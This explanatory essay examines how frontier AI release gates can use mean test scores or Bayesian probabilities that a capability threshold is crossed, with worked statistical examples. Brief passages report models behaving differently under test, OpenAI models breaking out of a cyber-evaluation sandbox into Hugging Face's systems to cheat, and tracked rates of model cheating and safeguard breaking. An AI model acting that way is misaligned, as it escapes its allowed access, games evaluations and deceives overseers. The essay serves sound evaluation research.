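# Mean scores or threshold-crossing probabilities: deciding when a frontier AI model may be released

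## What a deployment gate decides and what evidence it has

Companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, must decide whether to release each new model and with which safeguards. A deployment gate is the rule or procedure they use to decide. It concerns a small set of severe harms, such as help with building a biological weapon, and most of the evidence comes from tests before release.

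A round of testing yields many separate results, which someone has to condense before deciding whether to release the model. They can average the results, or use them to estimate the probability that the model has reached a level of ability at which an ordinary release would be dangerous. These two summaries of the same results can support opposite decisions.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

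A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do things that would make severe harm easier to cause. Developers usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and autonomous AI research, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous only when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. The ability to write propaganda in bulk, for example, is not enough by itself, because the propaganda still needs an audience.

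Each test item is a dangerous-capability task, which stands in for one step or skill that a severe harm would require. In biology, a task may describe a virology experiment that went wrong and ask for the cause, and evaluators compare the model's answers with those of trained professionals. In cybersecurity, the standard format is "capture the flag". The solver has to find a hidden piece of text, typically by exploiting a planted weakness in a program, and submit it to complete the task (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*).

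For automated AI research, the tasks are engineering tasks with measurable results. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) has models build AI agents, and its human baseline comes from two people who attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours. Those people could use an AI coding assistant running one of the models under test, which makes the baseline a higher bar than a person working alone. The automated system scored below the better of the two people on most tasks.

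A computer can mark most tasks of this sort, which makes them easy to repeat and to compare across models. But automated marking also encourages testers to favour whatever a machine can score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, raises this problem in its guidance for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network recommends checking automated marks against human judgement on a representative sample.

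In expert-led testing, or red-teaming, specialists probe the model and adapt their questions to what they find. This can reveal weaknesses that fixed sets of tasks miss, but the results depend on the team's members and instructions, the number of rounds, and the tools the model can use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, add that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low.

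Uplift studies, which compare people with and without the model, provide the evidence closest to what a gate must decide. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. On cell culture, one of those tasks, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. A pooled estimate of the improvement on a typical task, made afterwards, was about 1.4 times, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent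 with both no benefit and a doubling.

Models of that generation already beat experts on written biology tests. CSIS cites another study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Writing a protocol is evidently different from carrying it out. The trial's result does not transfer to the stronger models of late 2026, but it does show that a good test score can be far from finished laboratory work.

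Such trials are too expensive to run on every model. The Frontier Model Forum describes a rough sequence in which developers first compare the new model's scores with those of an older model they already consider safe. If the new model does better, they may test for skills that experts regard as bottlenecks. They simulate a larger part of the threat only when no bottleneck seems to remain. In practice, the stages often overlap.

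### From a worded threshold to a test

Published safety policies tie test results to action through if-then commitments. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a developer commits to adding security measures, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if its model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. The condition is a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) surveyed twelve company policies and found capability thresholds in nine, though the rules differ in detail.

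The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes risk and compute thresholds alongside capability thresholds. A capability threshold is defined by something the model can do. A risk threshold limits the estimated likelihood and size of harm from release. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, and it serves at best as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. Capability thresholds are the most common because capabilities are more closely related to harm than compute is, and because nobody can yet estimate risk reliably.

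A threshold's wording contains no test score, so someone has to translate it into something a test can measure. Gekker and colleagues give the example of an official who wants to know whether an AI system would let software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The official worries mainly about insiders, who already know the target, so scouting it from outside is no longer a relevant skill, and moving from one machine to another within the network matters most. The threshold then becomes the ability to do this with a high probability of escaping standard security software. Someone writes a test only after the threshold has been specified this way.

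Every step in that chain is a judgement, and the final test is a proxy. A capture-the-flag exercise, for example, covers only a limited part of a real attack. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that evaluations establish only lower bounds on a model's abilities, so no single benchmark can settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. Evaluators use the term "rule-out" for a conclusion that the evidence is strong enough to treat the threshold as not crossed. Failing to get a rule-out is a weaker finding than showing that a model is dangerous, but it was enough for these developers to add safeguards.

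### The two summaries

Take a set of n tasks. Let x₁ be the model's result on the first task, on a scale from 0 to 1, and so on up to xₙ. Give each task a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The mean score is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

With equal weights, this is the ordinary average. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) ranks automated research systems by their average improvement across 18 machine-learning tasks and three runs. The gaps between the leading systems were small compared with the variation between runs.

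The crossing probability is

P(θ ≥ τ | D)

where θ is the model's true ability, τ is the level at which the threshold lies, and D is all the evidence. With several thresholds, say one for biology and one for cyber, the any-threshold probability is the probability that the model has crossed at least one of them.

Once the weights are fixed, calculating the mean score takes only arithmetic. Calculating the crossing probability also requires a position for τ on some scale of ability, a model of how ability produces test results, and a view of what was plausible before testing. Evaluators can get these wrong or disagree about them. But a gate that uses the mean score relies on the same assumptions without stating them, because somebody still has to choose the score at which safeguards begin.

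A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model complies with by the average severity of the resulting answers. The product is measured in rubric points per query and is not a calibrated probability of real-world harm.

Averaging results can hide differences in models' strengths that counting threshold crossings reveals. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives a lower-stakes example, comparing two models on 80 prompts. In a single run, model A wins 41 of them, which looks like a tie. Over repeated runs, A is preferred with probability above 0.75 on 23 prompts and B on about 20 others, with no consistent winner on the rest.

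### Three quantities called "the probability"

Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks of one kind, once each, and solves nine. Its mean score is 45 per cent. We can estimate at least three different probabilities from this result, and people loosely call each of them "the probability" that the model succeeds or is dangerous.

The success rate is the share of tasks of this kind that the model would complete in the long run. The best simple estimate of it is again 45 per cent, but it is a different quantity from the score on these 20 tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar ones. According to *New Report*, a summary of that work by the US standards agency NIST, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the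 fixed questions but not on the wider population, because the second estimate must allow for chance in which questions were included in the test.

A malicious user may need only one success. If the success rate is p and the user makes k independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At a success rate of 45 per cent, five attempts, each at a different task, give about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Evaluators often report a related figure, pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts at it succeeds. Repeated attempts at the same task tend to fail for the same reason, so the formula can overstate the chance that one of them succeeds.

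Suppose the threshold is a success rate of 50 per cent, the tasks are independent, and every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent was equally plausible before testing. If the model solves nine of 20 tasks, the probability that its true success rate is 50 per cent or more is about 33 per cent. If it solves 90 of 200, the mean score is still 45 per cent, but the crossing probability falls to about 8 per cent.

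A gate that adds safeguards when the mean score reaches 50 per cent lets this model through after either 20 or 200 tasks. One that adds them when the crossing probability exceeds 10 per cent stops the model after 20 tasks but passes it after 200. The success rate and the chance of at least one success describe the model, whereas the crossing probability describes how much the evaluators know about it. Further testing can therefore raise or lower the crossing probability while the model stays the same.

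### Two ways for a gate to fail

A gate can release a dangerous model, or it can hold back a safe one.

Dangerous releases often follow tests that underestimate what a model can do. Evaluators may put less effort into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance through tools, prompting and repeated attempts, than a determined user would. Outside evaluators also often have restricted access and little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that wider access would reduce the number of missed capabilities. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each.

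Even a perfectly run test can provide little evidence about rare events. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers 520 independent prompts that produce no harmful output. If the model's true rate of harmful output is either one in 100 or one in 200, this result divides the odds of the worse rate by nearly 14. If the rate is either one in 1,000 or one in 2,000, the same result divides those odds by only about 1.3, which is very weak evidence. The same arithmetic applies to a dangerous task that a model rarely completes, although Kaur discusses harmful output rather than ability.

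A deployment gate holds back safe models when its test is easier than the real-world task it stands in for. The test may leave out the difficulty of obtaining materials, or the answers may have leaked into the training data. Models can also exploit loopholes in the scoring. According to CSIS, OpenAI models in a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. A score earned that way would not measure ability on the intended tasks, but the break-in itself was strong evidence of cyber ability.

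Holding back a safe model has downsides. Gekker and colleagues mention lost benefits and less trust in the evaluation when a real danger appears later. The Frontier Model Forum considers a missed capability worse than extra testing, but that doesn't settle how a developer should weigh the two errors.

Existing guidance does not settle whether a deployment gate should depend on a model's mean score or on the probability that the model has crossed a threshold. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk, and a crossing probability is neither. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews unsolved problems at each stage of risk management, including deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but by design it proposes no solutions.

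## Mean scores: what they measure and what they hide

### From single attempts to one number

To compute a mean score, an evaluator runs the model on each task, usually several times, and marks each run 1 for success or 0 for failure. Some marking schemes also give partial credit. The evaluator averages the runs to get a result for each task, then averages those results across tasks, with or without weights.

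The marking method alone can change a score greatly. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, reports that the model Gemma-4 scored 45.7 per cent on a set of multiple-choice questions when a program searched its written replies for an answer, and 86.6 per cent when the program used the probability the model assigned to each option. On tasks about identifying who was behind an attack, different scoring rules gave results up to 70 percentage points apart. An average over tasks with different marking rules therefore combines percentages that are not comparable.

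A mean score also depends on how the tasks are weighted. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, has a suite of 228 software tasks in 79 families of related tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and set out three ways of weighting the tasks. If every task has equal weight, the average describes a task picked at random from the suite. Giving every family equal weight makes the average describe a family picked at random, so a family of many near-identical tasks counts no more than a family of one. METR's weighting is between these two and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size.

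A model that solves all 16 tasks in one family and none of the four in another has a mean score of 80 per cent with equal task weights, 67 per cent with METR's weights and 50 per cent with equal family weights. Nguyen and Fithian treat the choice of weights as a choice of which problems to average over. Ideally, a deployment gate would use an average over the tasks a real attacker would face, weighted by how often each would come up, but nobody has a list of those tasks to sample from.

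### Why success on one task offsets failure on another

In an average, a high result on one task makes up for a low result on another. Suppose evaluators have ten families of dangerous-capability tasks. Model A succeeds 30 per cent of the time in every family. Model B always succeeds in three families and never in the other seven. Both have a mean score of 30 per cent.

Suppose an attack takes three steps, the three that B has mastered. B completes the attack every time. A completes it 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), if its successes on the steps are independent. If the attack also needs a fourth step from one of the other families, B can't complete it without help, and A completes it in fewer than one in 100 tries. The mean score is the same whichever families the attack draws on, so it can't be used to tell these cases apart.

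B is less artificial than it looks. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI system attempted the same METR task several times, all the runs ended the same way in 83 per cent of cases, compared with the 60 per cent or so they would have expected if the runs had been independent. That finding concerns single tasks, and results for a whole family of tasks may be less extreme. But *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which sorts test questions by subject and skill, found that models whose overall scores are within five percentage points of each other can have entirely different strengths.

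Now add ten easy families that both models always solve. Both mean scores rise to 65 per cent, though neither model has become more dangerous. A gate that adds safeguards at 50 per cent would pass both models on the original test and stop both on the longer one. Other changes to the test can lower both scores or push them apart:

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten original families | 30% | 30% |
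| Plus ten families that both always solve | 65% | 65% |
| Plus ten families that neither ever solves | 15% | 15% |
| Original ten, with B's three successes counting double | 30% | 46% |
| Original ten, with B's seven failures counting double | 30% | 18% |

A cut-off is therefore meaningful only for a fixed set of tasks with fixed weights and marking. If a developer replaces old tasks with harder ones, it has to set the cut-off again.

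*FUSE* gives an example of how task selection affects scores. Its chemistry and biology test has 3,773 multiple-choice questions, of which only 304 concern hazardous knowledge. The rest are mostly ordinary science. Scoring twelve commercial models on the 304 alone lowered their accuracy by 3.8 points on average and by up to 7.3 points. It also moved DeepSeek-V4-Pro ahead of GPT-5.5 into first place, although the gap between them was within the margin of error. The overall ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.93). In this case, the choice of questions mattered more for an absolute cut-off than for comparing models.

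Mean scores can also hide differences between models, because gains on some items can cancel losses on others. This affects the comparison with an older model that developers usually make first. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, constructs cases in which the mean over 100 items stays the same between two rounds of testing. In one, no item's score changes, and in another, 50 scores rise by 20 points while the other 50 fall by 20.

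Reynolds cites an experiment in which researchers added irrelevant text to test questions. In the median comparison, the mean score moved by less than one percentage point, while results on individual questions moved by nearly seven. The experiment changed the questions rather than the model, but a new model could likewise gain on dangerous tasks, lose on harmless ones and keep the same mean.

Reynolds also describes failures that no success elsewhere can offset. In a worked example about an AI legal assistant, a single untraceable citation in a finished memo counts against the system, however good the other memos are. A deployment gate could similarly require reliable success in one critical task family, regardless of how well the model does on others.

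Another option is to change the type of average. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) uses a family of means calculated by raising each score to a power p, averaging the results and taking the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak results pull the average down more. Averaging over values of p from −1 to 1 lowers GPT-5's score for general intelligence from 58 to 24 per cent, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7.

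Fourati wants to expose a model's weaknesses, on the view that general intelligence requires competence in every area. For a deployment gate, a model's strongest results are the greater concern. With p = ½, model B's score falls to 9 per cent while A's stays at 30, so B looks safer. With p = 2, B's score rises to 55 per cent, and as p grows further it approaches 100 per cent, B's result in its best families. The right value of p for a gate depends on the threat. The best result matters most if one mastered skill is enough to cause harm, but if the harm requires several skills that the user lacks, the model's weakest result among them matters most.

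### How uncertain a mean score is

For n independent tasks that a model either passes or fails, with a mean score of p̂, the standard error is

SE = √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

The standard error estimates how far the score would typically fall from the true success rate if evaluators repeated the test with new tasks of the same kind. The usual 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For a model that solves nine of 20 tasks, the standard error is 11 percentage points and the interval runs from 23 to 67 per cent. For one that solves 90 of 200, it is 3.5 points and the interval runs from 38 to 52 per cent. A model tends to pass or fail related tasks together, so a formula that treats tasks as independent underestimates the true error.

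The formula breaks down for very low scores, the ones a developer would most like to rely on. If a model fails all 20 tasks, p̂ is zero and so is the standard error. The interval shrinks to a single point, as if 20 failures proved the model could never succeed. If the model solves one task in 20, the interval starts at about −5 per cent.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use. The standard interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. That approximation can be poor for small tests.

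To measure the problem, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. A 95 per cent interval should contain the true rate 95 per cent of the time. The standard interval did so 92.5 per cent of the time with 100 questions, and less often on the smallest tests. Bootstrap intervals, which evaluators calculate by resampling the observed results, also fell short of 95 per cent.

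Two alternatives stayed close to 95 per cent even on very small tests: the Wilson interval, an adjusted formula from 1927, and a Bayesian interval that treats all success rates as equally plausible before testing. The simulation favours the Bayesian interval because it drew success rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes. But when Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, the Bayesian interval still generally did at least as well as the standard interval.

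Those coverage figures average over all success rates, and the standard interval performs much worse when success is rare. Suppose a model succeeds at some dangerous kind of task 5 per cent of the time. On a test of 20 independent tasks, it will fail all of them about 36 per cent of the time, and each time the standard interval will wrongly put its success rate at exactly zero. For the same 20 failures, the Wilson interval extends to about 16 per cent. A published result of "0 per cent, with no error" on such a test is therefore much weaker than it appears.

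### What mean scores are good for

A mean over many tasks is much steadier than any single result, since lucky and unlucky runs partly cancel. Quadrupling the number of independent tasks halves the standard error. Means also let evaluators compare models, as long as the models attempt the same tasks under the same conditions. A hard task then tends to lower every model's score, so the differences between models are easier to see.

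Small differences in mean scores still need careful interpretation. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) scored six small open models on 1,497 shared questions. Their mean accuracy ranged from 23.8 to 29.1 per cent. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly when tested separately, but only three did after correction for the number of comparisons. In a simulation of four equally good models, uncorrected tests found at least one false difference 19 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent. A developer that compares a new model with several older ones should expect an occasional false difference, and a gap of a point or two is a poor basis for a release decision.

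A single number is especially good for showing trends. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Like a mean, it condenses a suite of tasks into one figure. GPT-4's time horizon is about four minutes, and METR's plot, which ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026, shows exponential growth. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the growth, but they find that going from three minutes to 30 takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

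A rise in a mean score from 30 to 40 per cent need not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 70 to 80. But a mean works well for deciding when to test a model more closely, because a developer can act on a jump in the score without knowing how much ability it represents or where danger begins.

### Reporting a profile instead

The testing company Gray Swan publishes both kinds of result. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each model's average rate of cheating on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios and, separately, the success rates of attempts to break the model's safeguards. In November 2026, attempts to break GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards succeeded 1.4 per cent of the time for chemical misuse and 2.9 per cent for biological misuse, and the model cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. The corresponding figures for Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7, 6.2 and 8.0 per cent. Readers can compare the two models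 on each risk without deciding how much cheating is equivalent to a broken safeguard. The figures measure safeguards and behaviour, so they can't show whether either model has crossed a capability threshold.

*FUSE*, published in September 2026, makes the fullest case for such profiles. It measures how much a model knows about a hazardous field, how well its safeguards withstand increasing pressure over several rounds of conversation, and how severe its answers are when it complies. It reports severity together with how often the model doesn't comply. The measures have different units, so adding them would make no sense.

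A total would hide differences between the separate results. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 have almost the same estimated knowledge of chemistry and biology, but their defence scores are nearly 30 points apart on a 100-point scale. Claude Opus 4's defence score of 89.9 is itself an average of 97.0 for biology and 82.0 for chemistry, the field it knows more about.

*FUSE* multiplies compliance rate by average severity to get a composite score, which is almost the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo (69.6) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (69.0). GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with every request, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro withheld about one answer in ten but gave more severe answers when it complied. *FUSE* warns that the composite is a true expected value only if rubric points rise in proportion to severity and the rubric's four components deserve equal weight.

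The composite also depends on how evaluators score empty replies. Claude Opus 4.5 withheld 23 per cent of its answers, mostly by returning nothing, which suggests a filter outside the model. If an empty reply counts as safe, its composite is 58.3, the lowest of the twelve models. If evaluators assume the withheld answers would have been as severe as its others typically were, the composite is 73.0. The lower score describes the service as users experience it, but the higher one is more relevant if someone might remove the filter.

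Even the separate entries are unsuitable for an absolute cut-off. An AI judge marked the conversations and answers, and *FUSE* compared a sample of its marks with those of three human experts. The judge ranked the items in a similar order to the experts, but its scores averaged 24 points higher for defence and 18 points higher for severity. Its defence scores were furthest from the experts' on conversations where safeguards had failed worst. *FUSE* therefore uses the judge only to rank models.

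A profile has drawbacks too. Splitting 200 tasks into ten families of 20 makes the standard error for each family about three times that of the overall mean, and having ten results makes it more likely that at least one is high by luck. Someone also has to decide which result, or combination of results, should trigger safeguards. A developer that wants to keep a single headline figure could publish the spread across families next to it. In the ten-family example, the standard deviation between families is zero for model A and 46 percentage points for model B. The spread doesn't show where B is strong, but it does show that none of B's family results is close to its mean of 30 per cent.

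### When the test stops separating models

Both means and profiles lose their value when models solve nearly everything. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a test saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest level the test allows. If the scores are that close but not near the highest level, they call the test stagnant, since better models may still pull away from the rest.

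Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 language-model tests and found that nearly half showed saturation, with older tests more likely to. Tests compiled by experts lasted longer, while keeping the questions private made little difference. The "nearly half" is approximate because their measure compares the gap between the top five models with the statistical error, and they had to choose how strongly a test's size should reduce that error. Other choices left the ranking of tests much the same but moved most tests into a different saturation category, usually a neighbouring one.

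When models saturate a benchmark, their scores can't show that they fall short of a deployment threshold. Near-perfect scores don't show that the models have crossed the threshold either, because the tasks may be much easier than causing the harm they stand in for. In a small cybersecurity trial in *FUSE*, all three models scored between 98.7 and 100 per cent on public multiple-choice questions, so the scores give almost no indication of which model would be most useful to an attacker.

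The usual remedy is to write harder tasks, but that takes time and money. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), published in October by researchers from LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other groups, tests a remedy that uses the transcript of how the model solved the task in each run. Evaluators normally keep only the score, but two models that both succeed may differ in how well they went about it.

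The researchers simulated saturation with past models and tests in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group as a reference for predicting the abilities of the next. A task counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models had all solved it. The researchers used the remaining, harder tasks to measure each new model's true ability, with a statistical method that estimates model ability and task difficulty together. They gave the prediction methods only transcripts of saturated tasks that the new model had solved, so the predictions could not draw on its success rate.

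The best method had an AI judge compare pairs of transcripts. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, its mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used scores alone. This means it typically missed by about 0.5 on the ability scale, instead of 1.2. Three simpler methods did not clearly beat the baseline overall. They used features of the text, numerical representations of it, or marks for one transcript at a time.

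However, the baseline is easy to beat. It assumes no progress, giving every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models. A forecast that continued the recent trend would have been a harder test. When the four fields were analyzed separately, the improvement from pairwise judging was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. Those two fields matter most for a release decision based on cyber abilities, but the study did not include tests of dangerous biology.

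Hiding the models' reasoning made the squared error three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science. Companies often withhold the reasoning of their leading models, so an outside evaluator may have to work without it. Pairwise judging still beat the baseline for each of six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in a separate check on coding with all reasoning hidden.

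The method was least reliable when a new kind of model appeared. In early 2025, developers released the first large group of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In mathematics, judges that used late-2024 models for reference underestimated the five reasoning models in the sample by 2.1 to 3.0 units on the ability scale. The mean squared error was 6.20 for those models, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Removing the reasoning text from the transcripts only about halved the larger error. A deployment gate that relied on this method would have rated the new models as much weaker than they were, just as mathematical ability was rising sharply.

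## Estimating the probability that one threshold is crossed

To estimate a crossing probability, evaluators choose a quantity to measure and express the threshold as a value of that quantity. They describe their beliefs about the model's value before testing as a probability distribution, then update it on the results. The crossing probability is the share of the updated distribution at or above the threshold. The simplest quantity is a success rate on one kind of task. When tasks differ a lot in difficulty, evaluators can instead use a latent ability, an unobserved quantity inferred from many results.

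### Choosing the line

Gekker and colleagues say a capability threshold has to be reasonably convenient to measure and correspond strongly to the threat, and experts who look at the results should be able to agree on whether the model has exceeded it. They want any argument about the threshold to happen while the test is being designed, because a dispute over finished results does far more harm.

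A threshold of "a true success rate of 50 per cent on tasks of this kind" is easy to measure and to agree on. Whether it corresponds to the threat depends on what a model with that success rate would let someone do, which cannot be calculated from the test results.

### Eight successes in 20 tasks

Suppose a model attempts 20 independent tasks, once each, and solves eight. The threshold is a true success rate of 50 per cent. A release rule that compares the mean score with the threshold would allow the model's release, because its mean score of 40 per cent is below the threshold.

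For the crossing probability, let θ be the true success rate. The evaluators start from a prior, a curve that spreads their belief over the possible values of θ. A uniform prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. At any given θ, the chance of eight successes and 12 failures is proportional to θ⁸(1 − θ)¹². Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this quantity and rescales the result so that the total belief is 1:

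p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) × θ⁸(1 − θ)¹²

The updated curve is called the posterior. With a uniform prior, it is the standard curve Beta(9, 13). More generally, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes Beta(a + s, b + f) after s successes and f failures. Bowyer and colleagues recommend this method for small tests partly because it is easy, and they provide the few lines of code it needs.

Under Beta(9, 13), the probability of crossing the 50 per cent threshold is about 19 per cent. A gate with a maximum crossing probability of 5 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, would hold back the model that the mean-score gate passed.

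The middle 95 per cent of the posterior runs from 22 to 62 per cent, so the true value has a 95 per cent probability of lying in that range. An evaluator has to add a prior to get such a probability. Bowyer and colleagues point out that it is a mistake to read an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval the same way, as people often do.

With a uniform prior and 20 tasks, the crossing probability stays below 5 per cent only if the model solves six tasks or fewer, a score of 30 per cent. With 200 tasks, the model can solve up to 88, or 44 per cent. In this simple setting, the crossing rule is equivalent to a cut-off on the mean score, set below the threshold by a safety margin that shrinks from 20 percentage points to six as the test grows. A developer could reach the same decisions with mean scores, but would have to recalculate the cut-off for every test size.

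### How far the prior moves the answer

A Beta prior works like imaginary earlier results. Compared with the uniform prior, Beta(2, 8) adds one success and seven failures, which might suit a sceptic who has seen similar models do badly. Beta(8, 2) adds seven successes and one failure, which suits someone alarmed by recent progress. The table gives the probability under each prior that the true success rate is above 50 per cent.

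| Prior | Before testing | After 8 of 20 | After 80 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical, Beta(2, 8) | 2% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 19% | 0.2% |
| Alarmed, Beta(8, 2) | 98% | 64% | 0.9% |

After 20 tasks, the sceptic's gate passes the model and the other two hold it. The sceptic's crossing probability rises from 2 to 3 per cent, even though the score is below the threshold, because the model succeeded on 40 per cent of tasks and the sceptic had expected about 20 per cent.

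These are strong priors, each carrying as much weight as the results of eight tasks. With half that weight (one success and three failures, or the reverse), the crossing probabilities are 11 and 35 per cent, and both gates hold the model. After 200 tasks, the choice among the three priors in the table hardly matters, because all of them give a crossing probability below 1 per cent.

A developer with only 20 tasks can therefore get the decision it wants through its choice of prior. It could guard against this by fixing the prior before testing, whether that prior comes from experts or older models, and by publishing the results under several other priors.

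### When the model never succeeds

Developers would most like to report that a model failed every task. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row on independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 failures, the bound is about 14 per cent. A model that succeeds at one such task in seven would still fail all 20 about one time in 20. The uniform prior gives almost the same answer, with 95 per cent of the posterior below 13 per cent. For larger tests, the bound is close to 3 divided by n.

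Turning the formula round gives the number of clean trials, meaning trials without a single success, that a rule-out needs at 95 per cent confidence:

| To show that the success rate is below | Clean independent trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Showing that a model's success rate is below a threshold takes few tasks when the threshold is high, but the number needed soon becomes impractical as the threshold falls. METR's 228 software tasks would be too few to show a success rate below 1 per cent even if a model failed them all. Running one task 299 times would not help, because that limits the success rate on that task only.

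The figures in the table are minimums. If the model succeeds once, the number of trials needed to show a rate below 1 per cent rises from 299 to 473. A model with a true rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, has a 78 per cent chance of at least one success in 299 trials, so a developer that runs only the minimum will usually be unable to show that such a model is below the limit.

One faulty task that accepts a wrong answer can also add a false success to a run that would otherwise have none, so a test for a 1 per cent threshold needs an error rate well below 1 per cent. METR has the same problem at high success rates. It would like to know which tasks a model completes 99 per cent of the time, but explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it doesn't report this because it would need many more tasks, and because broken tasks and choices of method would affect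 the result much more than they affect the figures it does report.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The calculation for 20 tasks treats them as interchangeable, but solving eight easy tasks is weaker evidence of danger than solving eight hard ones. Item response models, which come from educational testing, deal with this by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each task together. A common form is

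P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Here θ is ability, d is the task's difficulty, and a controls how sharply success depends on the gap between them. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. One more unit of ability raises its chance to 73 per cent, and a second unit raises it to 88 per cent.

Software searches for the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit a table of results from many models on many tasks. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the analyst fixes both by convention.

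Evaluators can place a threshold on this scale by picking a reference task and the reliability at which success on it would be dangerous. Suppose the task has difficulty 0 and the evaluators estimate a model's ability at 1.0, with a standard error of 0.5. If they set the reliability at 50 per cent, the threshold is an ability of 0 and the probability that the model crosses it is about 98 per cent. If they set it at 80 per cent, the threshold rises to 1.39 and the probability falls to about 22 per cent.

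An item response model ranks AI models in the same order as their mean scores if every AI model attempts the same tasks equally often and the discrimination parameter a is the same for all tasks. The item response model can also compare AI models that took different tests, measure the difference in ability between two scores, and give a standard error for each ability estimate.

In its basic form, the method also assumes that one number describes a model's ability. That assumption fails for a model that always succeeds in some task families and never in others, unless the tasks in those other families are harder.

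Evaluators can check the fit by predicting results they have held back. Nguyen and Fithian divided METR's 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. On average, two new statistical models both did better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from predictions about AI systems that could handle tasks of roughly two to 15 minutes. Good average accuracy elsewhere doesn't guarantee accurate predictions near the deployment threshold, where evaluators need them.

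### The Epoch Capabilities Index

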